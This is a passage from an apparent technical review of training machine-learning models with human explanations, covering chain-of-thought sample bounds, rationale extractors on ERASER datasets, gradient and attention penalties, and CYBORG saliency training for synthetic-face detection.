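Pukdee and colleagues consider an explanation for linear models that gives the direction of the weights to within an angle τ. With many features and evenly spread data, this shrinks the second term by a factor of about sin τ. At an angle of 10 degrees, the term would reach the same value with roughly 33 times fewer labels. But the direction of the weights alone determines how a linear classifier sorts cases into two classes, so this explanation nearly specifies the classifier, and a highlight provides much less information. In more realistic tests on Yelp and YouTube data,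 the explanations came from simple keyword rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method beat the alternatives at most of the training-set sizes they tried.

### Reasons that show the steps

Written reasons can show the steps from the evidence to the answer. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) analyse training on such steps, known as a chain of thought. They start from the observation that a model with a slightly wrong method may give the right answer nearly all the time, while its steps are often wrong. Examples that include the steps would therefore expose the wrong method sooner than examples with only the answer.

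Call a model bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The information that the steps provide is

I(ε) = the minimum, over all bad models, of −ln P(answer and steps are both correct)

where P is the probability for a random case. If H contains finitely many models, including a correct one, then

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that reproduces all the training answers and steps will then be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. To prove this, note that a bad model passes one random example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and n examples with probability at most e^(−n·I(ε)). There are at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H|·e^(−n·I(ε)). The formula for n makes this equal to δ.

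The standard formula for training on answers alone has ε in place of I(ε). With a million candidate models, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, training on answers alone requires about 1,700 examples. If every bad model gets the answer or the steps wrong in at least half of all cases, I(ε) is at least 0.69, and 25 examples with steps are enough.

The gain depends on the task. Altabaa and colleagues simulated small machines that read ten symbols and accept or reject the sequence. The machine's successive states served as the reasoning steps. The researchers' formula predicted that showing these steps would reduce the number of training examples needed 600-fold, and the reduction in simulations was between 100- and 1,000-fold. In a second task, the predicted reduction was sixfold and the actual one was about fivefold. On the first task, revealing more of the steps had diminishing returns, so partial reasons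 may provide much of the benefit.

I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so under these assumptions adding steps can't hurt. It can hurt if no candidate model can reproduce the steps. Suppose some models always answer correctly but none ever matches the human steps. If training counts an example as correct only when both the answer and the steps match, every model fails every example, and the information in the answers is lost. Something similar could happen with human reasons, since two people rarely word the same reason the same way, and a model that has to match the wording may be learning style.

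### Hase and Bansal's test

These theorems assume that the learner can interpret a reason. Hase and Bansal tested this assumption with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a task they designed so that explanations should help.

Each input is a sequence of 20 numbers. The first is an index, say 962, and the second is an indicator, 1 or 2. The index belongs to a hidden explanation, here (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the indicator is 1, the label depends on whether the rest of the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on whether the rest contains more 17s than 27s. The training data had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices, so ten sequences shared each explanation.

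For every new sequence, a second model retrieved several explanations from the training data that seemed most relevant, and RoBERTa processed them together with the sequence. The system never retrieved a training sequence's own explanation, to avoid giving away the label. Accuracy was about 62 percent without explanations and above 98 percent with them. With ten times as many labels but no explanations, accuracy reached only 87 percent.

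Variations on the task showed what this success depended on:

- Removing the index from the sequences cut accuracy from 98.6 to 54.7 percent, because the search had nothing to match.
- Adding small random errors to the numbers in the explanations reduced accuracy to about 92 percent, even with a perfect search.
- When the data contained only a few different rules, with hundreds of examples of each, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as with them.

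When the researchers gave RoBERTa only the two numbers it had to count, its accuracy was around 75 percent, compared with more than 99 percent with the full explanation. This was the most surprising failure, because those two numbers should have been the most helpful explanation. The model evidently did not learn that they were instructions. Even full explanations failed when the relevant and irrelevant pairs always gave the same answer in training. The irrelevant pair was then a perfect shortcut, which is the case where people would most want a reason to settle which feature matters.

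Hase and Bansal then tried the method on three datasets with human explanations: e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. The task in the last two is to identify the relation between two marked items in a sentence.

| Dataset and number of training examples | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with retrieved explanations | Difference, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | 0.21 ± 1.00 |
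| e-SNLI, all 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | 0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval, 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | 0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval, all 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED, 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | 0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED, all 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | 0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, including those at the intermediate sizes tested. The margins of error allow for a gain of about a point, or more on SemEval, but not one close to the gain on the artificial task. SemEval and TACRED had only 203 and 169 explanations, so their results give little evidence about the effect of explaining every example.

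### Six preconditions

From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for the method to work:

1. The model can work out hidden information, such as a relevant fact or the exact task, better with the explanation than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links explanations to the new cases they would help with.
3. Explanations of some cases are useful for predicting the labels of others.
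4. The classifier knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the search model starts training.
6. The search model is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

They conclude that at least one condition fails on the real datasets, but they don't establish which. An e-SNLI example casts doubt on three of them. The first sentence describes a baby playing with toys and a guitar, the second is "A blonde baby", and the explanation for the label "neutral" is that not all babies are blonde. This explanation would help with very few other pairs of sentences, nothing as simple as an index number links it to those pairs, and RoBERTa may already have known that not all babies are blonde.

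TACRED's explanations are more reusable. One states that "'s husband" occurs between two names that are no more than five words apart, which would identify a spouse in many sentences. But this explanation would add little to a model already trained on thousands of labelled sentences, because the model would have learned what "husband" means from them. The last two conditions are the least worrying in practice, because engineers can improve the order of training and the quality of the starting models.

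### When the model already knows the reason

Hase and Bansal worried that people may be unable to tell a large model anything about a task that it hasn't already learned. They also expected an opposing trend, in which better models interpret explanations better and so make more use of them. Both trends have advanced considerably since RoBERTa. A strong model of 2026 could probably follow an instruction to count two particular numbers, but telling it that not all babies are blonde would add nothing it hasn't already learned.

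A reason teaches a model less when the model already knows part of it. If the model has already narrowed the 1,000 words down to 20 candidates, naming the right ten supplies 17 bits instead of 78. If it already knows the ten, naming them supplies nothing. Current models probably already know common-sense facts and ordinary word meanings. This is consistent with Dhaini and colleagues' finding that rationales from a language model can compete with human ones.

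However capable a model is, it can't deduce from general knowledge what the people who set a task want. A cancer registry may have its own rule for choosing between two possible tumor sites, and a website has to decide where offensive language becomes hate speech. People can often write such decisions down once as an instruction, which takes much less work than explaining thousands of examples. Reasons for individual examples should therefore be most useful when experts can apply a standard to a case but struggle to state it in advance.

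A model may also know the right reason but rely on a shortcut that fits the training labels equally well. A human reason can then indicate which rule to follow, even if it contains no new fact. But on tasks where models judge better than annotators, the human reason may be wrong.

Researchers could estimate how much a model has left to learn from rationales by collecting a small set and measuring how well the model predicts them. If it predicts nearly all of them, collecting more is unlikely to teach it much about the evidence. Poor predictions are harder to interpret. HateXplain's annotators agreed only moderately about which words to mark, so some of a model's errors on that dataset will be noise.

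## Models that select the evidence before they decide

Once a model can predict which words a person would highlight, researchers can make it decide from those words alone. In the usual design, an extractor marks words in the text, a mask hides the rest, and a predictor chooses the label from the marked words. In the story about Susan, if the extractor marks only the sentences about her calls and her five friends, the mask hides the presents and the thank-you cards from the predictor. Researchers can train the extractor on human highlights, and it can then mark new texts that have none.

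Models judge MultiRC answers more accurately when they read only the human highlight. An extractor that imitates the annotators should therefore bring some of that gain to new texts, but the first extractors trained only to imitate highlights did little for accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

### Training the two parts together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design without any human highlights. They used beer reviews, whose writers rate a beer's look and smell separately. For a review that gives the look five stars, the extractor should pick out a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Training uses only the ratings and minimises

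label loss + λ · number of marked words

where λ sets the price of each marked word. Without this second term, called a sparsity penalty, the extractor could simply mark everything. Lei and colleagues also penalised every switch between marked and unmarked words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

The researchers checked the extractor on about 1,000 reviews in which people had noted what each sentence was about. Of the words it marked as evidence about look, 96 percent came from sentences about look, compared with 81 percent when the researchers picked a similar number of words by attention weight. So labels alone can be enough to locate the evidence, at least when there are a great many labels and the evidence is in one or two sentences.

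If human highlights are available, they can replace the sparsity penalty:

label loss + λ · average highlight loss per word

The highlight loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gave to the annotator's decision to mark the word or leave it unmarked. This loss trains the extractor to reproduce the human highlights, and the highlights it produces determine what the predictor reads.

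The mask causes a training problem in both versions. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that parameter. Suppose the extractor gives a word a 0.70 probability of being marked, and a random draw turns this into 1 (marked) or 0 (masked). If a parameter change raises the probability to 0.71, the same draw nearly always gives the same result. The predictor then reads the same words and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient can't be used to determine whether the parameter change was an improvement.

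Lei and colleagues worked around this by drawing several masks for each text and making the ones with a low loss more likely. This works but is noisy, because a review of 145 words, the average length in their data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, and the loss of a whole mask doesn't show which of its words helped.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a smooth substitute for the random draw, which has since become standard in these models. For a word with probability p of being marked, the mask value is

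m = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/τ)), with s = ln(p / (1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀

The two g's are random numbers from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Take p = 0.70, τ = 1 and g₁ − g₀ = −0.2. The mask value is then 0.66, and if p rises to 0.71 it becomes 0.67. This slightly changes the predictor's input, so the loss can change too, and training can adjust the extractor. The draw still has the right probabilities, because when p = 0.70, rounding m to the nearest whole number gives 1 with probability 0.70.

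At τ = 0.1, the same word would have a mask value above 0.99. Lowering the temperature pushes mask values closer to 0 or 1 but makes the gradients more erratic. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Carton and colleagues use the mask value to blend each word with a placeholder, so at a value of 0.66 the predictor receives 66 percent word and 34 percent placeholder.

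### Better imitation, same accuracy

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format and trained Lei and colleagues' model on them with and without the highlights. Training on the highlights usually made the extractor's selections more like the annotators' but did little to improve the predicted labels. On FEVER, the extractor's word-level agreement with people rose from 0 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the F1 score for the labels went from 0.718 to 0.719. The label score rose most on e-SNLI, from 0.903 to 0.917, while agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.69. On film reviews, both scores fell slightly.

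Carton and colleagues then examined three of these datasets more closely, with the language model BERT serving as both extractor and predictor. Their results, in percent of labels correct, were:

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full text, trained on labels only | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selects first, trained on labels only | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Selects first, trained on labels and highlights | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
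| The full-text model, given the human highlight instead | 73.9 | 89.4 | 73.9 |

On MultiRC, the human highlights contain information that could add almost six points, but training the extractor on them produced a model one point worse than training without them. The same training lowered the score by two points on e-SNLI and raised it by half a point on FEVER.

The MultiRC extractor learned something from the annotators, since its agreement with them rose from 0.22 to 0.47. But it found only 53 percent of the words they had marked, and more than half of the words it selected were ones they had not marked.

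### Missing words and misleading highlights

Carton and colleagues tested how good an imitation of the human highlights has to be by damaging the highlights and giving the results to the full-text model. In one version they dropped a share of the highlighted words at random. In another they kept the whole highlight and added irrelevant words from the rest of the text.

On MultiRC, dropping about 40 percent of the highlight erased its advantage over the full text. Adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. This makes sense, because a predictor can ignore an extra sentence but can't recover a fact the mask has hidden.

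By this measure, an extractor has to find at least 60 percent of the text that humans highlighted to be of any use on MultiRC, and the plainly trained one found 53 percent. The comparison is rough, because an extractor's omissions aren't random and its predictor was trained on incomplete evidence, but it is consistent with the disappointing accuracy.

The training objective helps explain why the extractor missed so much. Annotators marked about 52 of the 336 words in an average MultiRC text. An extractor that marked nothing would therefore label about 85 percent of the words correctly, and the highlight loss penalizes a missed word no more than a wrongly added one.

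The extractor had less room for error on the other two datasets. On FEVER, the full-text model was already right 90 percent of the time, so the extractor would have to find more than 90 percent of the highlight just to match that accuracy. On e-SNLI, even perfect human highlights gave lower accuracy than the full text.

When Carton and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on human highlights, missing words still hurt more than added ones on MultiRC and FEVER, but added words hurt more on e-SNLI. Label leakage could explain this exception. If a model recognises the label from the pattern of highlights, extra highlights would disrupt that pattern.

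A complete human highlight can also mislead the model. On MultiRC, the model answered incorrectly for 26 percent of the highlights. It would have answered 27 percent of these cases correctly with the full text, so the highlight turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7 percent of all cases. The net gain of six points implies that highlights also corrected about 13 percent of all cases. Not all of the new errors mean that the highlight was bad, because any large change to the input will cause errors in some borderline cases.

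Some highlights do leave out important evidence, though. One claim in FEVER is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. According to the source text, Legendary has belonged to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016, but the human highlight omits this. Given only the highlight, the model judged the claim true.

### Four changes to the training

Carton and colleagues used these findings to change the model in four ways:

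- They made a missed word cost up to five times as much as an added one, which pushes the extractor to mark more.
- They had the extractor choose whole sentences, by averaging its scores over each sentence. They left this out for e-SNLI, whose texts are very short.
- They replaced the mask with tags. The predictor receives every word, along with a signal for "marked" or "unmarked", and learns for itself what to make of the signal.
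- They tried selective supervision, which uses a human highlight in training only if the predictor gets the right label from it. The aim was to filter out misleading highlights.

They trained every combination of these changes with several settings of λ, which made 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI. The best ones beat the full-text model on all three datasets:

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
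|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full text, trained on labels only | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Best model overall (with tags) | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Best model with a mask | 71.0 | 91.4 | 89.9 |

The gains on MultiRC and FEVER are statistically significant, but the gain on e-SNLI isn't. Picking the best of 72 models overstates the result because some will do well by luck, so a fresh test would probably show a somewhat smaller gain.

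Carton and colleagues also ran a regression across all the models, which is less affected by chance than comparing only the best ones. On MultiRC, penalizing missed words more heavily raised accuracy by 1.7 points, selecting whole sentences by 1.5 and adding tags by 1.2. On FEVER, the heavier penalty and the tags each raised accuracy by less than a point, and selecting whole sentences made no clear difference. On e-SNLI, tags lowered accuracy by a point on average, even though the single best model used them.

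The best MultiRC model selected 78 percent of what humans had highlighted, well above the 60 percent that the damage test suggested. It would have scored 74.5 percent if given the human highlights, so a better extractor could still add about three points. On FEVER, the score with human highlights is 91.6 percent, so a better extractor would add almost nothing.

Selective supervision made no significant difference to accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. On FEVER, the extractor's agreement with the useful highlights also fell from 0.79 to 0.61, although selective supervision should have made it better at imitating them. Carton and colleagues suspect that discarding highlights left too little training data.

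### What the mask guarantees

Tags don't guarantee that the predictor relies on the marked words, and accuracy figures don't show this drawback. A mask prevents the words that the extractor left out from influencing the predictor, but with tags the predictor receives the whole text. The extractor could mark the sentence about Susan's five friends while the predictor relied on the thank-you cards, and a person looking at the marks couldn't tell.

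On MultiRC and FEVER, this seems a poor trade, because the best masked models scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. On e-SNLI, the best masked model found 100 percent of the words that people had marked, but only 20 percent of the words it marked were ones they had marked, so it must have marked nearly the whole text and masked very little of it.

The film-review classifier that Strout and Zhang tested also uses the whole text, weighting each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would highlight it. Its accuracy was 90.0 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for a version that learned its weights from labels alone and 86.0 percent for one without weights. These are the best of several runs on 200 test reviews, so the advantage of human highlights over labels alone is three reviews.

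Even with a real mask, the extractor's choice of words can carry information that the words themselves don't contain, because the extractor reads the full text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example, which they admit they cherry-picked. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, the extractor marked a single full stop. If it marks full stops only in positive reviews, the predictor can get every label right from punctuation.

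They also trained an extractor to mark about 10 percent of each review, without training it to pick useful words. A predictor trained on the marked words reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent when given the same marked words, so those words contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that some of its success was memorisation.

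Liu and colleagues add a second extractor that searches for words which push the predictor towards the wrong label, then train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. Human highlights should also make it harder for the extractor and predictor to develop this kind of private code, since the highlight loss penalises an extractor that marks a full stop instead of the evidence.

However, human highlights are not always the right standard for an extractor. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, imagine a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. No doctor would highlight the name, but an extractor that marks it exposes a shortcut in the data. This is a good argument against grading an extractor by its agreement with people when the purpose is to find out what a model has learned, but a weaker one against training on highlights to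 stop the model from learning the shortcut.

### Is it worth hiding the rest?

Models that select evidence first are often less accurate than models that read the whole text. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compared several selecting models, trained without highlights, with a standard classifier. On film reviews, the standard classifier had an F1 score of 0.965 and the basic two-part model 0.930. On abstracts from invasion biology, the scores were 0.776 and 0.753, and some of the more elaborate selecting models scored below 0.66.

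Their own model classifies from the full text and learns separately to mark the words that matter to its decision. It matched the standard classifier on both datasets, but the marks again explain the decision without restricting the text the model uses to make it. A comparison model they trained on the human highlights scored 0.980 on the film reviews but only 0.730 on the abstracts, so the highlights brought no consistent benefit there either.

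Training is difficult partly because the extractor needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, while the predictor needs good selections to become competent. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and find that it affects small models most. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, their smallest model's accuracy was 96.8 percent with the whole image and 79.7 percent when it had to select about 15 percent of the image.

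Training this model to copy the selections and predictions of a larger one brought its accuracy back up to 93.6 percent. A mid-sized model reached 88.9 percent without a teacher, 96.7 percent when it copied only a teacher's selections, and 70.2 percent when it copied only the predictions. Showing a model where to look can help a great deal, provided that the selections suit the model.

The teacher here was another neural network, and a similar predictor had already used its selections successfully. There is no similar assurance that a model can predict well from human highlights. The students also had much more room to improve than Carton and colleagues' models, whose accuracy without highlights was already within two points of the full-text model's.

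With current language models, the more promising arrangement is to provide the evidence alongside the full text. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, tested this on reports that investigators write at the scene of a death. The task is to predict whether the death was an overdose. Experts listed the relevant kinds of evidence, such as injection equipment or a history of opioid use, and an extractor picked out sentences that matched. The researchers then trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on different inputs:

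| Input | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 | Accuracy of Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| Extracted evidence only | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Full report and extracted evidence | 84.7 | 84.9 |

The evidence helped when added to the report but could not replace it. With both, Llama decided only about 14 more of the 927 test reports correctly. Qwen decided about 56 more correctly, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance.

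Three larger language models labelled the sentences using the experts' list, and the extractor was trained on their majority vote. No human highlights were used, so they can't explain the gain. Some of it may instead come from the larger models being better at interpreting the reports. Finding out how much would require repeating the experiment with sentences that the experts had marked themselves.

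A separate evidence step can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *G-SHARE* (2026), a language model classified incident reports with 83.3 percent accuracy, whether or not it used the step. The reports were short, so the model could probably find the evidence on its own. The researchers kept the step because it lets experts check the evidence the model selected.

In one confirmed overdose in Gupta and colleagues' study, the extractor selected only the statements that no illicit drugs were found and that the family knew of no drug use, and the classifier got the case wrong. An expert could have corrected the selection before the classifier used it. Experts' corrections also raised the extractor's F1 score from 0.60 to 0.68. The experts most often added synonyms that the extractor had missed and removed items found at the scene that it had mistaken for a history of drug use.

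## Penalising a model for looking at the wrong evidence

An explanation loss raises the training loss when a model relies on the wrong parts of the input. Unlike a mask, which restricts what the model can use, it leaves the whole input in place. Training minimises the label loss plus λ times the gap between the model's attribution and the human rationale. Only the training examples need rationales, and the finished model processes new cases as usual.

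Researchers who use such a loss have to choose how to compute the attribution and how to measure the gap. The attribution has to be smooth, because training requires calculating how it changes when the parameters change slightly. The usual choices are gradients, attention weights and, for images, maps computed from a network's last layers.

### Small gradients where nothing should matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradient as the attribution. Their rationales mark the features that should not matter. For one training example, the loss is

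−ln p_y + λ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k ln p_k )²

Here p_k is the model's probability for class k, and p_y is its probability for the correct class. Each x_d is a single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, and A_d is 1 if the rationale marks that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The full version also includes a standard penalty on large parameters.

Ross and colleagues did not require large gradients on the relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They should even be small in clear cases, since a slight change to one pixel in an image of an obvious 7 shouldn't affect the model's answer.

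The penalty is easy to work out for a linear classifier with two classes. If p is the probability of one class and w_d is the weight of feature d, the gradient of ln p is (1 − p)·w_d and the gradient of ln(1 − p) is −p·w_d, so their sum is (1 − 2p)·w_d. The penalty for an irrelevant feature is λ times the square of this sum. Suppose such a feature has a weight of 2 and p is 0.9. The sum is then −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56λ. Cutting the weight to 0.5 at the same confidence reduces the penalty to 0.16λ. But at p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the weight, so training can also lower the penalty by making the model's predictions less confident, and only the label loss counteracts this.

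The best-known test used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network got 96 percent of ordinary test digits right. When trained on the images with squares, it got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images. When Ross and colleagues penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

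Researchers normally choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Here the held-out data usually contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it can still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ made the network's predictions no better than guessing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test itself, so even their modest gains from attribution penalties are a best case.

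In another test, a network could sort tiny coloured images equally well by checking either whether the four corner pixels were the same colour or whether the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. It always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for using the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This required marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

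The penalty could also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. When it covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without it. When it covered only the corners, the rationale was still correct, but the network learned more slowly from small numbers of examples, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

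Ross and colleagues had planted all of these shortcuts, and a program could mark them exactly. The tests show that a penalty can move a model off a known shortcut, but they are weak evidence of how well it works with imperfect marks made by people. The paper also has a method that needs no marks. It trains a network, penalises the features with the largest gradients, and trains again. An expert can then choose among the resulting models. One round was enough to recover normal accuracy on the digits with grey squares.

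### Telling attention where to go

Language models compute attention weights anyway, which makes them a convenient target. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* adds this term to the label loss:

−(1/n) · Σ_i [ h_i · ln a_i + (1 − h_i) · ln(1 − a_i) ]

Here n is the number of words, h_i is 1 if word i is highlighted and 0 if it isn't, and a_i is the word's attention weight in the model's last layer. The term counts as much as the label loss (λ = 1).

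For example, an annotator might highlight "truly superb" in the review "the acting is truly superb". The table shows, with invented numbers, four ways a model could divide its attention among the five words.

| Word | Target | Before training | After some training | Lowest possible loss | Nearly all on "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
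| is | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| truly | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| superb | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Loss | | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Attention weights add up to 1, so two words can't both reach a target of 1. If all the attention is on the two highlighted words and one has the share a, their part of the loss is −ln(a·(1 − a)), which is lowest when a is one half. With m highlighted words, the loss summed over all words can't fall below m·ln m, which is 0 for one word, 1.39 for two and 23 for ten.

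An unreachable target does no harm by itself, because training only follows changes in the loss. The more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that a model that concentrates on "superb", the decisive word, has a loss almost as high as before training. The annotator marked both words as evidence without saying that they matter equally, but the loss is lowest when their weights are equal. Dividing each target by the number of highlighted words, as HateXplain does, makes the targets reachable (0.5 and 0.5) but keeps them equal. If a text has no highlights, every target is 0, and the loss is lowest when the model spreads its attention evenly.

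### Results for four language models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tests this loss on six datasets, some in several versions, for a total of 14 tasks. Four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters learned each task three times with the attention loss and three times without it. The changes below are relative changes in F1 score.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Of these, consistent gains | Largest gain | Largest loss |
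|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | 14% | 1% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | 7% | 7% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | 4% | 5% |

A gain counts as consistent if a confidence interval computed from the three runs lies entirely above zero. By the same standard, six of the 56 combinations of model and task got consistently worse. Three runs are too few for reliable intervals, but the attention loss clearly isn't a general improvement. ModernBERT's 22 percent gain was on HateXplain, where its label-only score had been unusually low.

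The most interesting gain is BERT's 14 percent in deciding whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. This gain was on topics missing from the training data, where BERT's score rose from 0.69 to 0.79. That nearly matched its score on familiar topics, which rose by 1 percent, from 0.81 to 0.82. A plausible reason is that BERT had been relying on topic words, and the highlights trained it to use the wording of arguments in general. But the same highlights lowered Pythia's score by 7 percent on both familiar and new topics, and neither ModernBERT nor GPT-Neo improved on new topics.

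These highlights are also unusually informative because they define the label. In the original dataset, annotators marked the words that formed an argument, and a sentence was labelled "argument" if it contained such words. Eight other tasks work the same way. In one, for example, the label is whether a sentence mentions a person, and the rationale is the person's name. Only in HateXplain and e-SNLI did people highlight words as reasons for a label. On e-SNLI, by far the largest of the datasets, the average effect ranged from nothing to a loss of 2 percent. With so many labels, the models had probably found the useful words already.

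Sufficiency did not reliably predict which tasks would benefit. For BERT, more sufficient highlights went with larger gains. The correlation was −0.49, which is negative because lower scores mean better sufficiency, but with only six datasets this could easily be chance. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

For individual texts, the relationship went the other way. Models were right more often on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best, by 62 percentage points for regularised BERT on arguments about new topics. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* concludes that sufficiency measures how the context interacts with the highlight, not how informative the highlight is. At least part of this pattern follows from the definition of sufficiency, which is the model's confidence in the correct label on the full text minus its confidence in that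 label on the highlight, so higher values are worse. A value above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes its answer right. A value below −0.5 requires a probability below 0.5, which makes the answer wrong when there are two labels. Extreme values will therefore separate right from wrong answers however good the highlights are.

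### CYBORG and synthetic faces

An image network has no words to attend to, but its last layers contain a rough map of what it found where. Boyd and colleagues used this map in *CYBORG*. The last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of positions in the image, produces a set of small maps f₁ to f_N, each showing where one learned feature occurs. The network's final layer gives each map a weight for the predicted class, and the weighted sum is the model's saliency map:

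s_model = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

The researchers scale this map from 0 to 1, shrink the human saliency map to the same size and minimise, for each image,

(1 − α) · ‖s_human − s_model‖² − α · ln p_y

With α = 0.5, the value they used, the two terms have equal weight, which corresponds to λ = (1 − α)/α = 1 in the general formula. Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this one also requires high saliency where people marked the image. Unlike attention weights, the map's values don't have to add up to 1, so a network could in principle match several marked regions at once. The map also takes little computation because it requires no extra gradients.

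The training set contained the 1,821 images (919 real and 902 synthetic) that the 363 crowd workers had judged correctly. Boyd and colleagues trained four standard networks ten times each and tested them on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic test faces came from six generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that was standard at the time.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random synthetic face as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table averages their results over the six generators.

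| Network | Labels only | Labels and human maps | Labels only, seven times the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ResNet | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Inception | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Xception | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The human maps helped all four networks, and on average they helped more than training on seven times as many images. That comparison supports the paper's best-known claim, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the additional images came from the same sources as the original ones. They taught the networks little about other generators, and Xception did much worse with them than without. People who want a better detector would normally collect images from more generators, and the paper doesn't compare human maps with that approach.

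The claim also has exceptions. The larger dataset did better in four of the 24 combinations of network and generator, all involving StyleGAN2 or its close relative StyleGAN2-ADA. The paper describes the test generators as withheld from training, but half of the synthetic faces in the annotation task came from StyleGAN2. More data therefore helped most on the generator that had supplied it. On StarGANv2, detectors trained with human maps did no better than guessing, scoring between 0.47 and 0.51.

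A follow-up by Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, extends the method to detecting fake irises, such as those used to fool an iris scanner, and finding abnormalities in chest X-rays. The X-ray maps are based on where radiologists looked while they wrote their reports. For DenseNet, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on irises and from 0.73 to 0.76 on X-rays. Label-only training needed 2.4 times as much data to match the result for irises and 6.1 times as much for X-rays.

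The researchers also searched for the best α and the best measure of the gap between the maps. For faces, the best α was between 0.25 and 0.45, so the human maps counted for more than the labels. With these settings, AUC for DenseNet rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For irises and X-rays, the best α was between 0.55 and 0.85.

The follow-up tested on faces from the same six GANs, the newest of which was StyleGAN3, so it provides no evidence about the diffusion models and other generators that have since replaced them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how well people spot fake faces, notes that detectors often get worse on generators they weren't trained on, so good results on GANs may not carry over. The group's more recent *VISER* (2026) holds out one kind of attack at a time and compares several sources of saliency maps under the CYBORG loss, but it does so for fake irises rather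 than faces. CYBORG is best read as a result about small training sets and an older generation of fakes.

### Random evidence works too

A gain over label-only training doesn't prove that the model learned from the rationales. An extra term in the loss makes it harder for a model to fit its training data closely, which can itself improve results on new data, an effect called regularisation. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the gain remains when they replace the human rationales with meaningless ones.

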